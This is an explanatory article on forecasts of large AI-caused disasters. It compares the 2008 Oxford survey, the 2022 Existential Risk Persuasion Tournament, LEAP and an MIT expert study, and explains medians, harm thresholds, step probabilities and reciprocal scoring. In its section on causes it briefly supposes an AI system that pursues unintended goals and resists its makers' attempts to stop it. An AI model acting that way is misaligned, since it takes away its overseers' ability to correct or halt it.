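# Forecasts of AI disasters below extinction scale: what tournaments and expert surveys have found

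## What is being forecast, and who is asked?

Forecasts of AI disasters estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a large loss of life or money by a stated date. Since 2008, researchers have asked about human extinction and about smaller disasters, which range from an accident that kills fifty people or a cyberattack that costs 100 billion dollars to the death of a tenth of humanity. They have put these questions to conference audiences, AI scientists, economists, policy specialists, members of the public and people with a record of accurate prediction. The answers are judgements because AI has not caused enough disasters of these sizes to calculate a rate from the historical record, so researchers collect and compare many people's probability estimates.

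Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction, and a forecast of survival to 2100 can't be scored until then. A question about a billion-dollar accident within two years can be scored when the two years are up. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country…*, asked whether people would widely blame such a disaster on an AI cyberattack before 2025. The site's forecasters gave it a 1 percent chance, and it did not happen. Forecasters for a similar project, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, settled on 4 percent for a state-backed, AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure in a G20 economy, and no qualifying attack occurred. Two such results are very weak evidence of accuracy, since forecasts of 20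 percent would also have fit these outcomes. Several dozen would begin to show whether events these forecasters give a 5 percent chance happen about 5 percent of the time.

A smaller disaster might also change what people do before a larger one happens. A warning shot is a smaller AI-caused disaster that people survive and recognise as AI's doing, and that comes before a much worse one. An AI-designed epidemic that everyone thought was natural would not qualify, however many people it killed, because nobody would learn anything about AI from it. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises one survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind most of the recent studies. It reports that some respondents expected warnings to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of the world's people.

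Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave another reason for collecting such numbers in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). People who argue about AI policy already rely on estimates of the danger, he said, but seldom state them. Published probabilities let readers say how much they disagree, and why. Karger compared the work with the surveys of economists' inflation forecasts that have run since the 1960s. He also admitted that nobody knows how to get good estimates from people for very improbable events. That difficulty should be smaller for disasters that respondents think fairly likely, which is another reason to ask about smaller disasters.

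### Superforecasters, experts and the middle answer

A superforecaster is someone researchers have selected for a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines superforecasters as people who met one of two standards. They either finished in the top 2 percent for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored in the early 2010s by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public website for geopolitical forecasting. Most qualified through the tournament.

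A domain expert is a participant whom researchers chose for knowledge of a field, and an AI expert is one whose field is AI. The label is used broadly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute began in 2025 and surveys repeatedly, had 339 experts when Murphy and colleagues described it. They included highly cited machine-learning scientists, technical staff at leading AI companies, prominent economists, and policy specialists from non-governmental organisations. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held in 2022, had 169 participants. Its experts came from several fields, and only about 30 answered the AI questions as AI experts.

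*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls the superforecasters generalists and the experts specialists. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events whose outcomes were soon known. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's AI forecasts with the institute, notes that there is little evidence that this skill carries over to technical subjects, to forecasts decades ahead or to events without precedent. AI experts know the subject, but researchers chose them for that knowledge, not for a record of accurate predictions.

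Researchers usually report a group's median forecast, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Suppose five people put the chance of some disaster at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 10 and 60 percent. The median is 1 percent. The mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by five, is about 14 percent, mostly because of the one person who answered 60. A median limits the influence of extreme answers, but it also hides them. The XPT and LEAP figures for disasters are medians. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study based partly at MIT that surveyed 272 experts, reports means, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the others.

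"The median expert" is also shorthand for a position in a ranking. A different person may occupy it on every question.

### Thresholds, horizons and steps

A threshold is how much harm an event must cause to count, and a horizon is the date by which it must have happened. Three thresholds recur. LEAP's most recent questions on disaster define a harm event as one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. In an AI catastrophe, AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, or over 800 million people at today's population. The XPT's organisers defined AI extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000, so the term covers cases in which a few thousand people survive.

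When thresholds use the same measure, such as deaths, the probability must fall or stay level as the threshold rises, because any event that kills a billion people also kills a million. For example, someone who gives a 5 percent chance to at least a billion deaths contradicts themselves by giving 3 percent to at least a million. The probability must also rise or stay level as the deadline moves later, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

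Historically, larger disasters have also been rarer. The blog post *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of the world's people within a decade, which implies an annual chance of about 2 percent. With a threshold of 10 percent, the annual chance drops to about 0.2 percent. All 11 events were epidemics, wars or famines, so the count doesn't establish a rate for AI disasters, but it gives some idea of how steeply frequency can fall as disasters get larger.

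The rule does not hold when the units differ. An AI cyberattack that does 100 billion dollars of damage and kills nobody is a harm event under LEAP's definition, but it would not meet a threshold of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable harm to things such as democracy and privacy. A bloodless, permanent dictatorship would qualify under their definition, but it would be a harm event under LEAP's only if it also did 100 billion dollars of damage.

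Their respondents also answered in a different form. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the study's interactive charts, they were asked how likely each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, was over the next five years. Each expert split 100 points among the levels. The levels are separate bands, so an expert can consistently give fewer points to a smaller harm than to a larger one. The chance of *at least* a given level is the total for that band and all those above it. An expert who puts 15 points on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic" gives a 25 percent chance to a harm that is severe or worse.

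Where thresholds do nest, they show how readily people expect a disaster to grow. The step probability is the chance that a disaster which reaches one threshold also reaches the next, and it comes from dividing the larger threshold's probability by the smaller one's. Suppose someone gives 10 percent to an AI disaster that kills at least a million people by 2100, and 2 percent to one that kills at least a billion:

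step probability = 2 percent ÷ 10 percent = 20 percent

The division works because every future counted in the 2 percent is also counted in the 10 percent. Out of a hundred possible futures, ten contain a million-death disaster, and in two of those ten the toll passes a billion. The resulting 20 percent applies to futures, not to single disasters. If a future has several million-death disasters and only one of them grows, the chance that any particular one grows is below 20 percent. The ratio also doesn't show the order of events. In the two worst futures, the first AI disaster could kill a billion people, with no smaller one before it as a warning.

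Trouble starts when the two probabilities are medians of a group. Take three invented respondents:

- Ana gives 4 percent to a million deaths and 2 percent to a billion, so her own step is 50 percent.
- Ben gives 10 percent and 0.1 percent, a step of 1 percent.
- Carla gives 50 percent and 25 percent, a step of 50 percent.

The group's median forecasts are 10 percent for a million deaths and 2 percent for a billion. Dividing the second by the first gives 20 percent, a figure none of the three people believes, since it combines Ben's answer to one question with Ana's answer to the other. Dividing each person's own forecasts first and then taking the median gives 50 percent.

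Finding the typical respondent's ratio between two forecasts requires the individual answers. To find the share of all catastrophic risk that LEAP respondents attributed to AI, the institute computed each person's ratio and then took the median. When a study publishes only medians, dividing one by another gives a rough description of the group's figures, and the result can be far from what a typical member thinks. In the XPT, the groups also differ slightly, since 30 AI experts answered the question on catastrophe and 29 answered the question on extinction.

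### What counts as caused by AI

An AI disaster could happen in several ways. A person could misuse AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. An AI system that runs a hospital network or a railway could fail by accident. Autonomous weapons or AI advice could leave armies less time to think, so that they stumble into a war or escalate one. People could also lose control of an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and resists their attempts to stop it.

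Even setting aside death-toll thresholds, forecasting questions differ on what counts as an AI disaster. Suppose a government laboratory uses AI to design a virus that kills a great many people. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 survey at an Oxford conference asked about deaths caused by "superintelligent AI", so the virus would count only if the system far surpassed human abilities. One long-running Metaculus question requires an AI "failure-mode", which excludes the virus because the system did what its users wanted. Questions about loss of control also exclude it. LEAP's respondents named deliberate weaponisation among the likely sources of a harm event, so they would evidently count it. Saeri and colleagues have one category for weapons and cyberattacks, in which a human uses AI as a tool, and another for dangerous capabilities, which covers misuse, misaligned goals and accidents.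 They say an AI-assisted bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so adding up the probabilities of their 24 risks would count some disasters twice.

The nesting argument applies to causes as well as to sizes. Every loss-of-control disaster is an AI-caused disaster, so a consistent person must think an AI-caused disaster is at least as likely as a loss-of-control disaster. Two surveys can therefore get different numbers from people with the same beliefs if one asks about all AI-caused disasters and the other asks only about loss of control.

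A question's wording also determines how closely AI must be linked to the harm. The anonymously written prediction-market question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* required the harm to result directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output, in a single event that would not have happened without the AI. It excluded ordinary software bugs and simple narrow-purpose models. The RAND question required only "substantial AI involvement". In its summary of the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute refers variously to catastrophes "directly caused by AI", "AI-driven" events and "AI-related" catastrophe, which are different criteria. If a nuclear war began after an AI early-warning system misread a radar signal, the war would surely be AI-related, but whether AI had directly caused it would be open to dispute.

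Respondents read such phrases differently. Some LEAP members wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others disagreed and treated the main non-AI dangers as large risks in their own right. The XPT question was simply whether AI would cause the deaths, and the teams' written arguments covered pathogens that an AI releases by accident or on purpose, military systems that set off a nuclear war, and machines that use up the resources people need to live.

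### The main studies

The studies below differ in method as well as wording. The XPT's participants argued in teams for months and could win rewards for accuracy and persuasion. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI tried to find out why. They considered both existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) and a wider set of bad outcomes.

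| Study | Year | Who answered | Threshold | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference survey | 2008 | Participants in a conference on global catastrophic risks | 1 million deaths; 1 billion deaths; extinction | 2100 |
| XPT | 2022 | Superforecasters; domain experts, about 30 of them AI experts | More than 10 percent of people die within five years; fewer than 5,000 people left | 2030, 2050, 2100 |
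| Metaculus infrastructure question | 2023 | 84 users of the website | Infrastructure disaster costing over 1 billion dollars, widely attributed to an AI cyberattack | End of 2024 |
| Adversarial collaboration | Published 2024 | 22 people: worried domain experts, and sceptics who were mostly superforecasters | Existential catastrophe; a wider set that includes the loss of half the population with a large fall in wellbeing | 2100; the next 1,000 years |
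| Saeri and colleagues (MIT study) | Late 2025, published 2026 | 272 AI experts | More than 1 million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars lost, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 |
| LEAP, ninth wave | May–June 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters, general public | At least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage | 2050 |
| LEAP, ninth wave | May–June 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters, general public | More than 10 percent of people die within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 |

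## What did the 2008 Oxford conference survey find?

The Oxford survey was an informal questionnaire at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference of 17 to 20 July 2008. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that studied threats to humanity as a whole, hosted the conference to advance knowledge and raise academic interest in a neglected area, according to its announcement, *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008). Participants gave their best guesses at the chance that various kinds of disaster would happen before 2100, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the medians in a five-page report, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

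The questionnaire covered eight kinds of disaster, with three thresholds for each: at least a million dead, at least a billion dead, and human extinction. Another question asked for the overall chance of extinction from any cause. The median forecasts for superintelligent AI were 10 percent for a million dead, 5 percent for a billion and 5 percent for extinction. A billion people were about 15 percent of the world's population in 2008, so the billion-death threshold is a little higher than the one for an AI catastrophe. It also has no five-year limit.

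The first three columns of figures below are the survey's medians. The last three are the step probabilities those medians imply.

| Disaster before 2100 | 1 million dead | 1 billion dead | Extinction | Step: million to billion | Step: billion to extinction | Step: million to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Superintelligent AI (total killed) | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
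| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 31% | 13% | 4% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 33% | 20% | 7% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 33% | 10% | 3% |
| Single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 7% | 3% | 0.2% |
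| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% | – | – | – |

Molecular nanotech weapons are hypothetical weapons made by machines that assemble materials molecule by molecule.

### From a million deaths to extinction

AI ranked near the bottom as a cause of a million deaths, with only a nanotech accident having a lower median. Yet it tied with nanotech weapons as the most likely cause of extinction. Its rank changed because the medians imply a 50 percent chance that a superintelligent AI disaster that kills a million people would end in extinction, compared with about 7 percent for an engineered pandemic, 3 percent for nuclear war, and 0.08 percent for a natural pandemic.

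Sandberg and Bostrom's report gives no reasons for the answers, so any explanation is a guess. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, point out that to cause extinction, a pathogen would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and get past every countermeasure. Evolution may also limit the deaths, since a germ that kills its hosts quickly often spreads less well. A superintelligent machine that was killing people deliberately would not have those limits, and it could respond to attempts to stop it. Someone who imagines such a machine killing a billion people may see little reason for it to stop there. That would produce a high step probability for AI, although this assumes the killing is deliberate.

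The gap between AI and natural pandemics is so wide that it probably reflects a real difference in what the participants believed. Smaller gaps in the table are less reliable. For example, the median estimate for extinction is 50 percent of the median estimate for a million deaths in the case of AI, and 20 percent in the case of nanotech weapons. A difference of that size could easily arise from dividing medians that came from different participants.

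### Why the two 5 percent figures need care

The medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are equal, but this doesn't necessarily mean respondents thought an AI that killed a billion people would certainly kill everyone. Each median was calculated separately, so the two can match even when most people gave different answers to the two questions. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, both groups put the probability of AI extinction well below that of AI catastrophe.

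Suppose five respondents gave these forecasts:

| Respondent | 1 billion dead | Extinction | Own step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Second | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Third | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Fourth | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Fifth | 50% | 10% | 20% |

Both medians are 5 percent, as in the survey. Only the third respondent thinks that a billion deaths would mean extinction. The median of the five respondents' own probabilities of extinction given a billion deaths is 20 percent, whereas the two medians suggest 100 percent.

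Subtracting the medians is just as unsafe. Five minus five is zero, but that doesn't show that the group saw no chance of an AI disaster that kills a billion people and leaves survivors. In the invented group, the fourth respondent gives that outcome a 12 percent chance and the fifth gives it 40 percent.

At least half of those who answered put extinction by superintelligent AI at 5 percent or more, so if they were consistent, they also gave at least 5 percent to a billion deaths. Rounding may partly explain why the figures for a billion deaths and extinction match. People who guess at rare events tend to write 1, 5 or 10 percent, so a participant who leaned towards 6 percent for a billion deaths and 4 percent for extinction could easily have written 5 for both.

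### What the AI question covered

The AI row, "Total killed by superintelligent AI", excludes less capable AI systems, though the report does not define superintelligence. When invited to name other risks, at least one participant suggested a high-tech attack on "brittle IT-based societies". Later surveys often count such an attack as an AI disaster if AI helped carry it out, but in 2008 it was a suggestion separate from the AI row.

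The question's narrow wording probably raises the implied chance that an AI disaster killing a million people would go on to cause extinction. Lesser AI systems seem far more able to kill a million people than to kill everyone, so leaving them out lowers the estimate for a million deaths more than the estimate for extinction. For example, if including them had raised the median for a million deaths from 10 to 20 percent and left extinction at 5 percent, the implied chance would have been 25 percent instead of 50. Nobody knows what participants would have answered, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

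The forecasts also include the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence before 2100. Imagine a participant who thought there was a 40 percent chance of one arriving, a 25 percent chance that it would kill at least a million people if it did, and a 12.5 percent chance that it would kill everyone:

chance of a million deaths = 40 percent × 25 percent = 10 percent

chance of extinction = 40 percent × 12.5 percent = 5 percent

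Dividing the second result by the first cancels out the 40 percent and leaves 50 percent. A participant who thought superintelligence much less likely to arrive could have given much lower forecasts with the same ratio. The ratio therefore reflects how bad participants thought a hostile superintelligence would be, not how soon they expected one.

"Total killed" also adds up deaths across disasters, so ten that killed 100,000 people each would together reach a million. The pandemic rows cover only the single biggest outbreak. A question about the single biggest AI disaster would have produced the same or a lower chance of a million deaths, so the gap between AI and pandemics would probably have been wider.

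### Who answered, and who left blanks

The text of the report does not state how many people took part. Its appendix plots every answer as a grey dot, shifted slightly so that the dots don't hide one another, so a reader would have to count them to get a number. Later reviews don't supply one. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, list the survey among their AI estimates and describe the method as an informal survey, with no count. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that the 2008 survey and several others each had "a decent number of participants", but gave no figure for it. Without the number, nobody can tell how far a few more responses would have moved the medians.

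Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, but warned that some might have meant a probability of zero rather than no opinion. Counting those blanks as zeros could lower a median substantially. For example, if nine people answered 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 30 percent, the median would be 5 percent. If four more people left the question blank to mean zero, the median of all thirteen would be 1 percent.

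Blanks might also have distorted the steps. A participant who thought AI could kill a million people but could not kill everyone might have written 2 percent in the first box and left the last one blank. Leaving out that blank raises the median for extinction but doesn't change the median for a million deaths, so the step from a million deaths to extinction comes out too high. The report doesn't give the number of blanks or the columns they were in.

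The participants had also chosen to spend several days at a conference about global catastrophes, so they probably worried about them more than their colleagues did. When Bostrom later cited the survey in a footnote to *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), he described the respondents as mainly academic experts whose views were "not necessarily representative of the wider expert community".

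Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt." They pointed to unpacking bias, the tendency to give something a higher total probability when a question splits it into named parts, and to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. People at a conference on catastrophes hear plenty of examples. Sandberg and Bostrom also mentioned optimism and pessimism, which could push the answers either way.

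Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, add a concern about conference surveys. Averaging many guesses helps when the guesses are independent, because individual errors then tend to cancel out. People at the same event may influence one another and so err in the same direction. Beard and colleagues rate simple surveys of expert opinion as medium for rigour and low for handling uncertainty. These ratings are for the method in general, and the Oxford survey looks like a weak example of it.

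### How later writers used the figures

Later writers mostly cited the survey's extinction estimates and not its figures for smaller disasters. Bostrom used the 19 percent median for extinction from any cause to support his claim that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for the century were "fairly typical". He also cites, in the same footnote, the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change. Its assumption of a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year comes to about 9.5 percent over a century. Rowe and Beard argue that Nicholas Stern picked a number his audience would not find too low and did not mean it as a prediction. If they are right, the Stern figure gives the survey little independent support.

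In a 2015 report on twelve risks to civilisation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance of an extreme AI disaster in the next hundred years at between 0 and 10 percent. Rowe and Beard trace that range to two named sources, the informal Oxford survey and a blog post.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the survey's median estimates for extinction, 0.05 percent from a natural pandemic and 2 percent from an engineered one, as the first of three ways to estimate the danger. They warned that the respondents had received no calibration (practice in matching their stated probabilities to how often things happen) and that the survey did not adjust for who had chosen to reply. Their other estimates, based on laboratory accident risks and on the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks, allow a rough check on the survey.

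Those estimates were far lower. Spread evenly over the 92 years to 2100, the survey's 2 percent is about 0.02 percent a year. That is about 160 times the highest of the other estimates, 0.00014 percent a year for biological and chemical terrorism, and about 14,000 times the lowest, 0.0000016 percent a year for accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their models conservative, and the models also include guesses, such as a one in 10,000 chance that a pandemic from pathogen research would end in an existential disaster. The models leave out future improvements in the technology for making pathogens, which the conference participants may have had in mind. The survey could therefore be closer to the truth, but a gap of two to four orders of magnitude is a good reason not to rely on its extinction figures.

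Nobody had a similar check for the AI row. Every AI estimate that Beard and colleagues reviewed in 2020 relied at least partly on opinion.

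## What did the 2022 tournament find about AI catastrophe and extinction?

When Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock began planning the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2021, they found few earlier forecasts of the same dangers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a survey that people at a conference had answered very quickly (it sounds like the Oxford one) and about reports that each gave one person's estimate. The best known of these reports was a table of personal guesses in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Karger and Tetlock wanted a large group to answer the same questions, explain their answers in writing and argue about them for months.

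The XPT ran from June to October 2022. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of AI extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent. The AI experts' median was about 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about 8 times for extinction.

### Who took part

The organisers recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although some published summaries swap the two numbers. Two analysts read each applicant's publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third person settled disagreements.

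Karger saw reasons why the experts' forecasts might be biased in either direction. Those who worry most about AI or pandemics may have preferred to spend fifty hours reducing the danger instead of forecasting it. But 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many think preventing human extinction is one of the best ways.

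Superforecasters also chose whether to join. Three told Karger that they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and would rather do something else with their time. If others felt the same and never replied, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general, and the true gap between superforecasters and AI experts is wider than the gap in the XPT's figures.

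According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 19 percent of superforecasters and 51 percent of experts dropped out of the tournament.

### Four rounds of forecasting

The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, before seeing anybody else's answers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind. Superforecasters worked with superforecasters, and experts worked with experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions on an online platform and could revise their forecasts.
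3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to deal with one another's arguments, and asked for revised forecasts.
4. Each team looked at what other teams had forecast, and its members revised again if they had learned something.

Every participant answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction. They also answered a random selection from 45 other questions that were nearer-term or more specific, such as how much a developer would spend on the largest AI training run, and could choose to answer more. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in total, according to Karger. They could not change their forecasts after 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

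The organisers paid participants for persuasion as well as accuracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

### How reciprocal scoring works

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people for accurate predictions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works poorly for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run substitutes are hard to find. The XPT's organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

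Two teams of weather forecasters in separate rooms illustrate the reasoning. Each team can win a prize by guessing the other's forecast of the chance of rain tomorrow. The teams cannot talk, but each knows that the other has the same charts and wants to win. The best guess about the other team's forecast is whatever the charts support, so each team studies them. The organiser can pay out tonight without waiting to see whether it rains.

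In the XPT, participants gave their own forecast for each question and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. Suppose that on some question the superforecasters' median turns out to be 1 percent and the experts' median 6 percent, and that three invented participants had written the following:

| Participant | Own forecast | Guess for superforecasters | Guess for experts | Total miss |
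|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 8% | 2% | 5% | 1 + 1 = 2 points |
| Erin | 8% | 7% | 9% | 6 + 3 = 9 points |
| Farid | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 0 + 4 = 4 points |

Dev wins. Dev and Erin think the disaster equally likely, but Erin has assumed that most people agree with her. Farid comes second although his own forecast is far below everyone else's. (Adding up percentage points keeps the example simple. A rule for very rare events would also have to penalise someone who writes 1 percent when the answer is 0.01 percent, a miss of less than one point.)

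The weather example works because the two teams can't confer and have no reason to expect each other to be biased. The XPT met neither condition very well. Its superforecasters and experts spent weeks on the same teams, and a participant could do well by learning that superforecasters tend to give low answers, without considering whether those answers are right. If both groups share a mistake, participants score better by predicting it.

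Superforecasters did better than experts at this task, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well. The superforecasters' advantage may come from familiarity, since they are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years.

Participants with high reciprocal scores, meaning they predicted other participants' forecasts well, thought disaster less likely. Among superforecasters, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent overall and 0.088 percent for the top-scoring fifth. Among AI experts, the median for an AI catastrophe was 12 percent overall and 3 percent for the top fifth, which may have been only six people. This is a reason to favour the lower numbers if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are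 also good at predicting events. There is some evidence that high reciprocal scores go with accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether they go with accurate forecasts for 2100.

### The questions and the medians for 2100

For the extinction question, forecasters estimated the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The catastrophe question used the same dates but defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of people within five years. Both groups gave much lower probabilities for the earlier dates. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe by 2030, for example, was 0.01 percent.

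Karger's team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used phrases like "AI risk" for harms ranging from annoyance to extinction. The AI questions came with background reading that listed seven earlier estimates of the danger, four of which were 5 percent. The list may have kept some participants closer to 5 percent than they otherwise would have been.

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. "Experts" means specialists in the danger named in each row, except in the two rows for any cause, where it means all the tournament's experts.

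| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction through causes outside human control, such as asteroids | about 0.004% | 0.004% | about 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

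Both groups thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. But the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe, with a median forecast of 4 percent, almost twice their figure for AI. In the Oxford survey, AI also moved up the ranking as the threshold rose from a million deaths to extinction.

The table has no row for disease because the organisers left the question about biological catastrophe out of the main tournament, after funders worried that published answers might help somebody plan an attack. They asked about natural and engineered pathogens only once, in a survey after the tournament ended. They did ask about extinction, and the superforecasters' median for an engineered pathogen was 0.01 percent, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement found that surprising. Ord had rated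 engineered pandemics a far greater risk than nuclear war, although he was estimating the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction.

The 3 percent forecast for extinction caused by AI comes from the AI specialists, while the 6 percent forecast for extinction from any cause comes from all the experts, so dividing the first by the second doesn't give AI's share of the extinction risk.

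### Is the gap large or small?

The AI experts' forecasts were higher than the superforecasters' by 2.6 percentage points for extinction and almost 10 points for catastrophe. The relative gap was larger for extinction, where the experts' figure was 8 times the superforecasters', compared with 5.6 times for catastrophe.

Karger declined to choose between the two measures, since the right one depends on how the reader will use the numbers. Ratios matter for estimates of expected harm. An AI catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people at today's population, so a 12 percent chance means at least 96 million expected deaths and a 2.13 percent chance means at least 17 million. A government that compares the cost of a safety rule with the deaths it might prevent would find the rule 5.6 times as valuable at the experts' 12 percent as at 2.13 percent.

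The difference in percentage points matters more when there is a target. If a government wanted the chance of an AI catastrophe to be below 5 percent, it would already have met that target if the superforecasters' median forecast were right, but would need to cut the risk by more than half if the AI experts' median were right.

### How much individuals differed

The organisers published 95 percent confidence intervals around the median forecasts of extinction from any cause, and the intervals are fairly narrow. The upper bound is about twice the lower bound for superforecasters, about three times for specialists in a given danger and for experts from other fields, and about five times for people who study extinction risks in general.

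These ranges show how much the median might have changed if the organisers had drawn another sample of similar people. They are a poor guide to how much individual forecasts differed. If 60 out of 100 people write 1 percent, the median is firmly 1 percent, whether the other 40 write 0.5 percent or 50 percent. People tend to write round numbers, which makes a narrow range more likely.

Individual answers varied widely. One participant has since written that they put the chance of extinction from AI at 22 percent, nearly sixty times the superforecasters' median. Another recalled someone in their group who thought no such disaster could happen unless God decided to end the world. People who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the variation comes from how fragile people think the world is and isn't specific to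 AI.

### What the public said

Karger's team also asked the questions of several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their median forecast was 2 percent for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5 percent for extinction from any cause. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Karger at first wondered what he had gained by consulting the specialists.

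The team then showed the same people eight or ten rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning (about one in 300,000), and asked again. This time their median forecast was one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and one in 15 million for extinction from any cause. Although they had learned nothing new about AI, their forecast for it was 600,000 times lower than before.

One explanation is that people who write "2 percent" often mean only "very unlikely", and the examples taught them how small a probability can be. Another is that the examples pulled their answers down. A later experiment by Karger's team gave some support to the second explanation. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list of examples, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. These people may believe that AI extinction is as unlikely as anything on the list,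 whatever the list contains, in which case neither 2 percent nor one in 30 million is a good measure of their opinion.

At the time of the interview, the team had not tried the same thing on superforecasters or experts. An employee of the institute, commenting personally under the announcement, expected a smaller effect on both, because most of the experts already had opinions about these risks and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. A reader replied that even an effect far smaller than the public's could matter, since a thousandfold drop would turn 0.38 percent into about one in 260,000.

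### What months of argument changed

Participants first forecast alone, so the organisers could compare their forecasts before and after discussion. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5 percent to 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' estimate fell from 6 percent to 3 percent.

The gap between the medians therefore fell by roughly half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. The ratio fell less, from 12 to 8 times as high for the experts as for the superforecasters. All of the narrowing came from the experts, because the superforecasters moved away from them.

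Karger warned against reading much into this result. It is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, which is doubtful when people have been talking in teams for months. News during those months may also have changed opinions about AI. And half the experts dropped out, which can lower the median even if nobody changes their forecast. For example, five experts who answer 1, 3, 6, 10 and 20 percent have a median of 6 percent. If the two most worried leave, the median falls to 3 percent.

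Forecasts on other questions changed even less. The institute concluded that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds, although they were offered money for persuading others.

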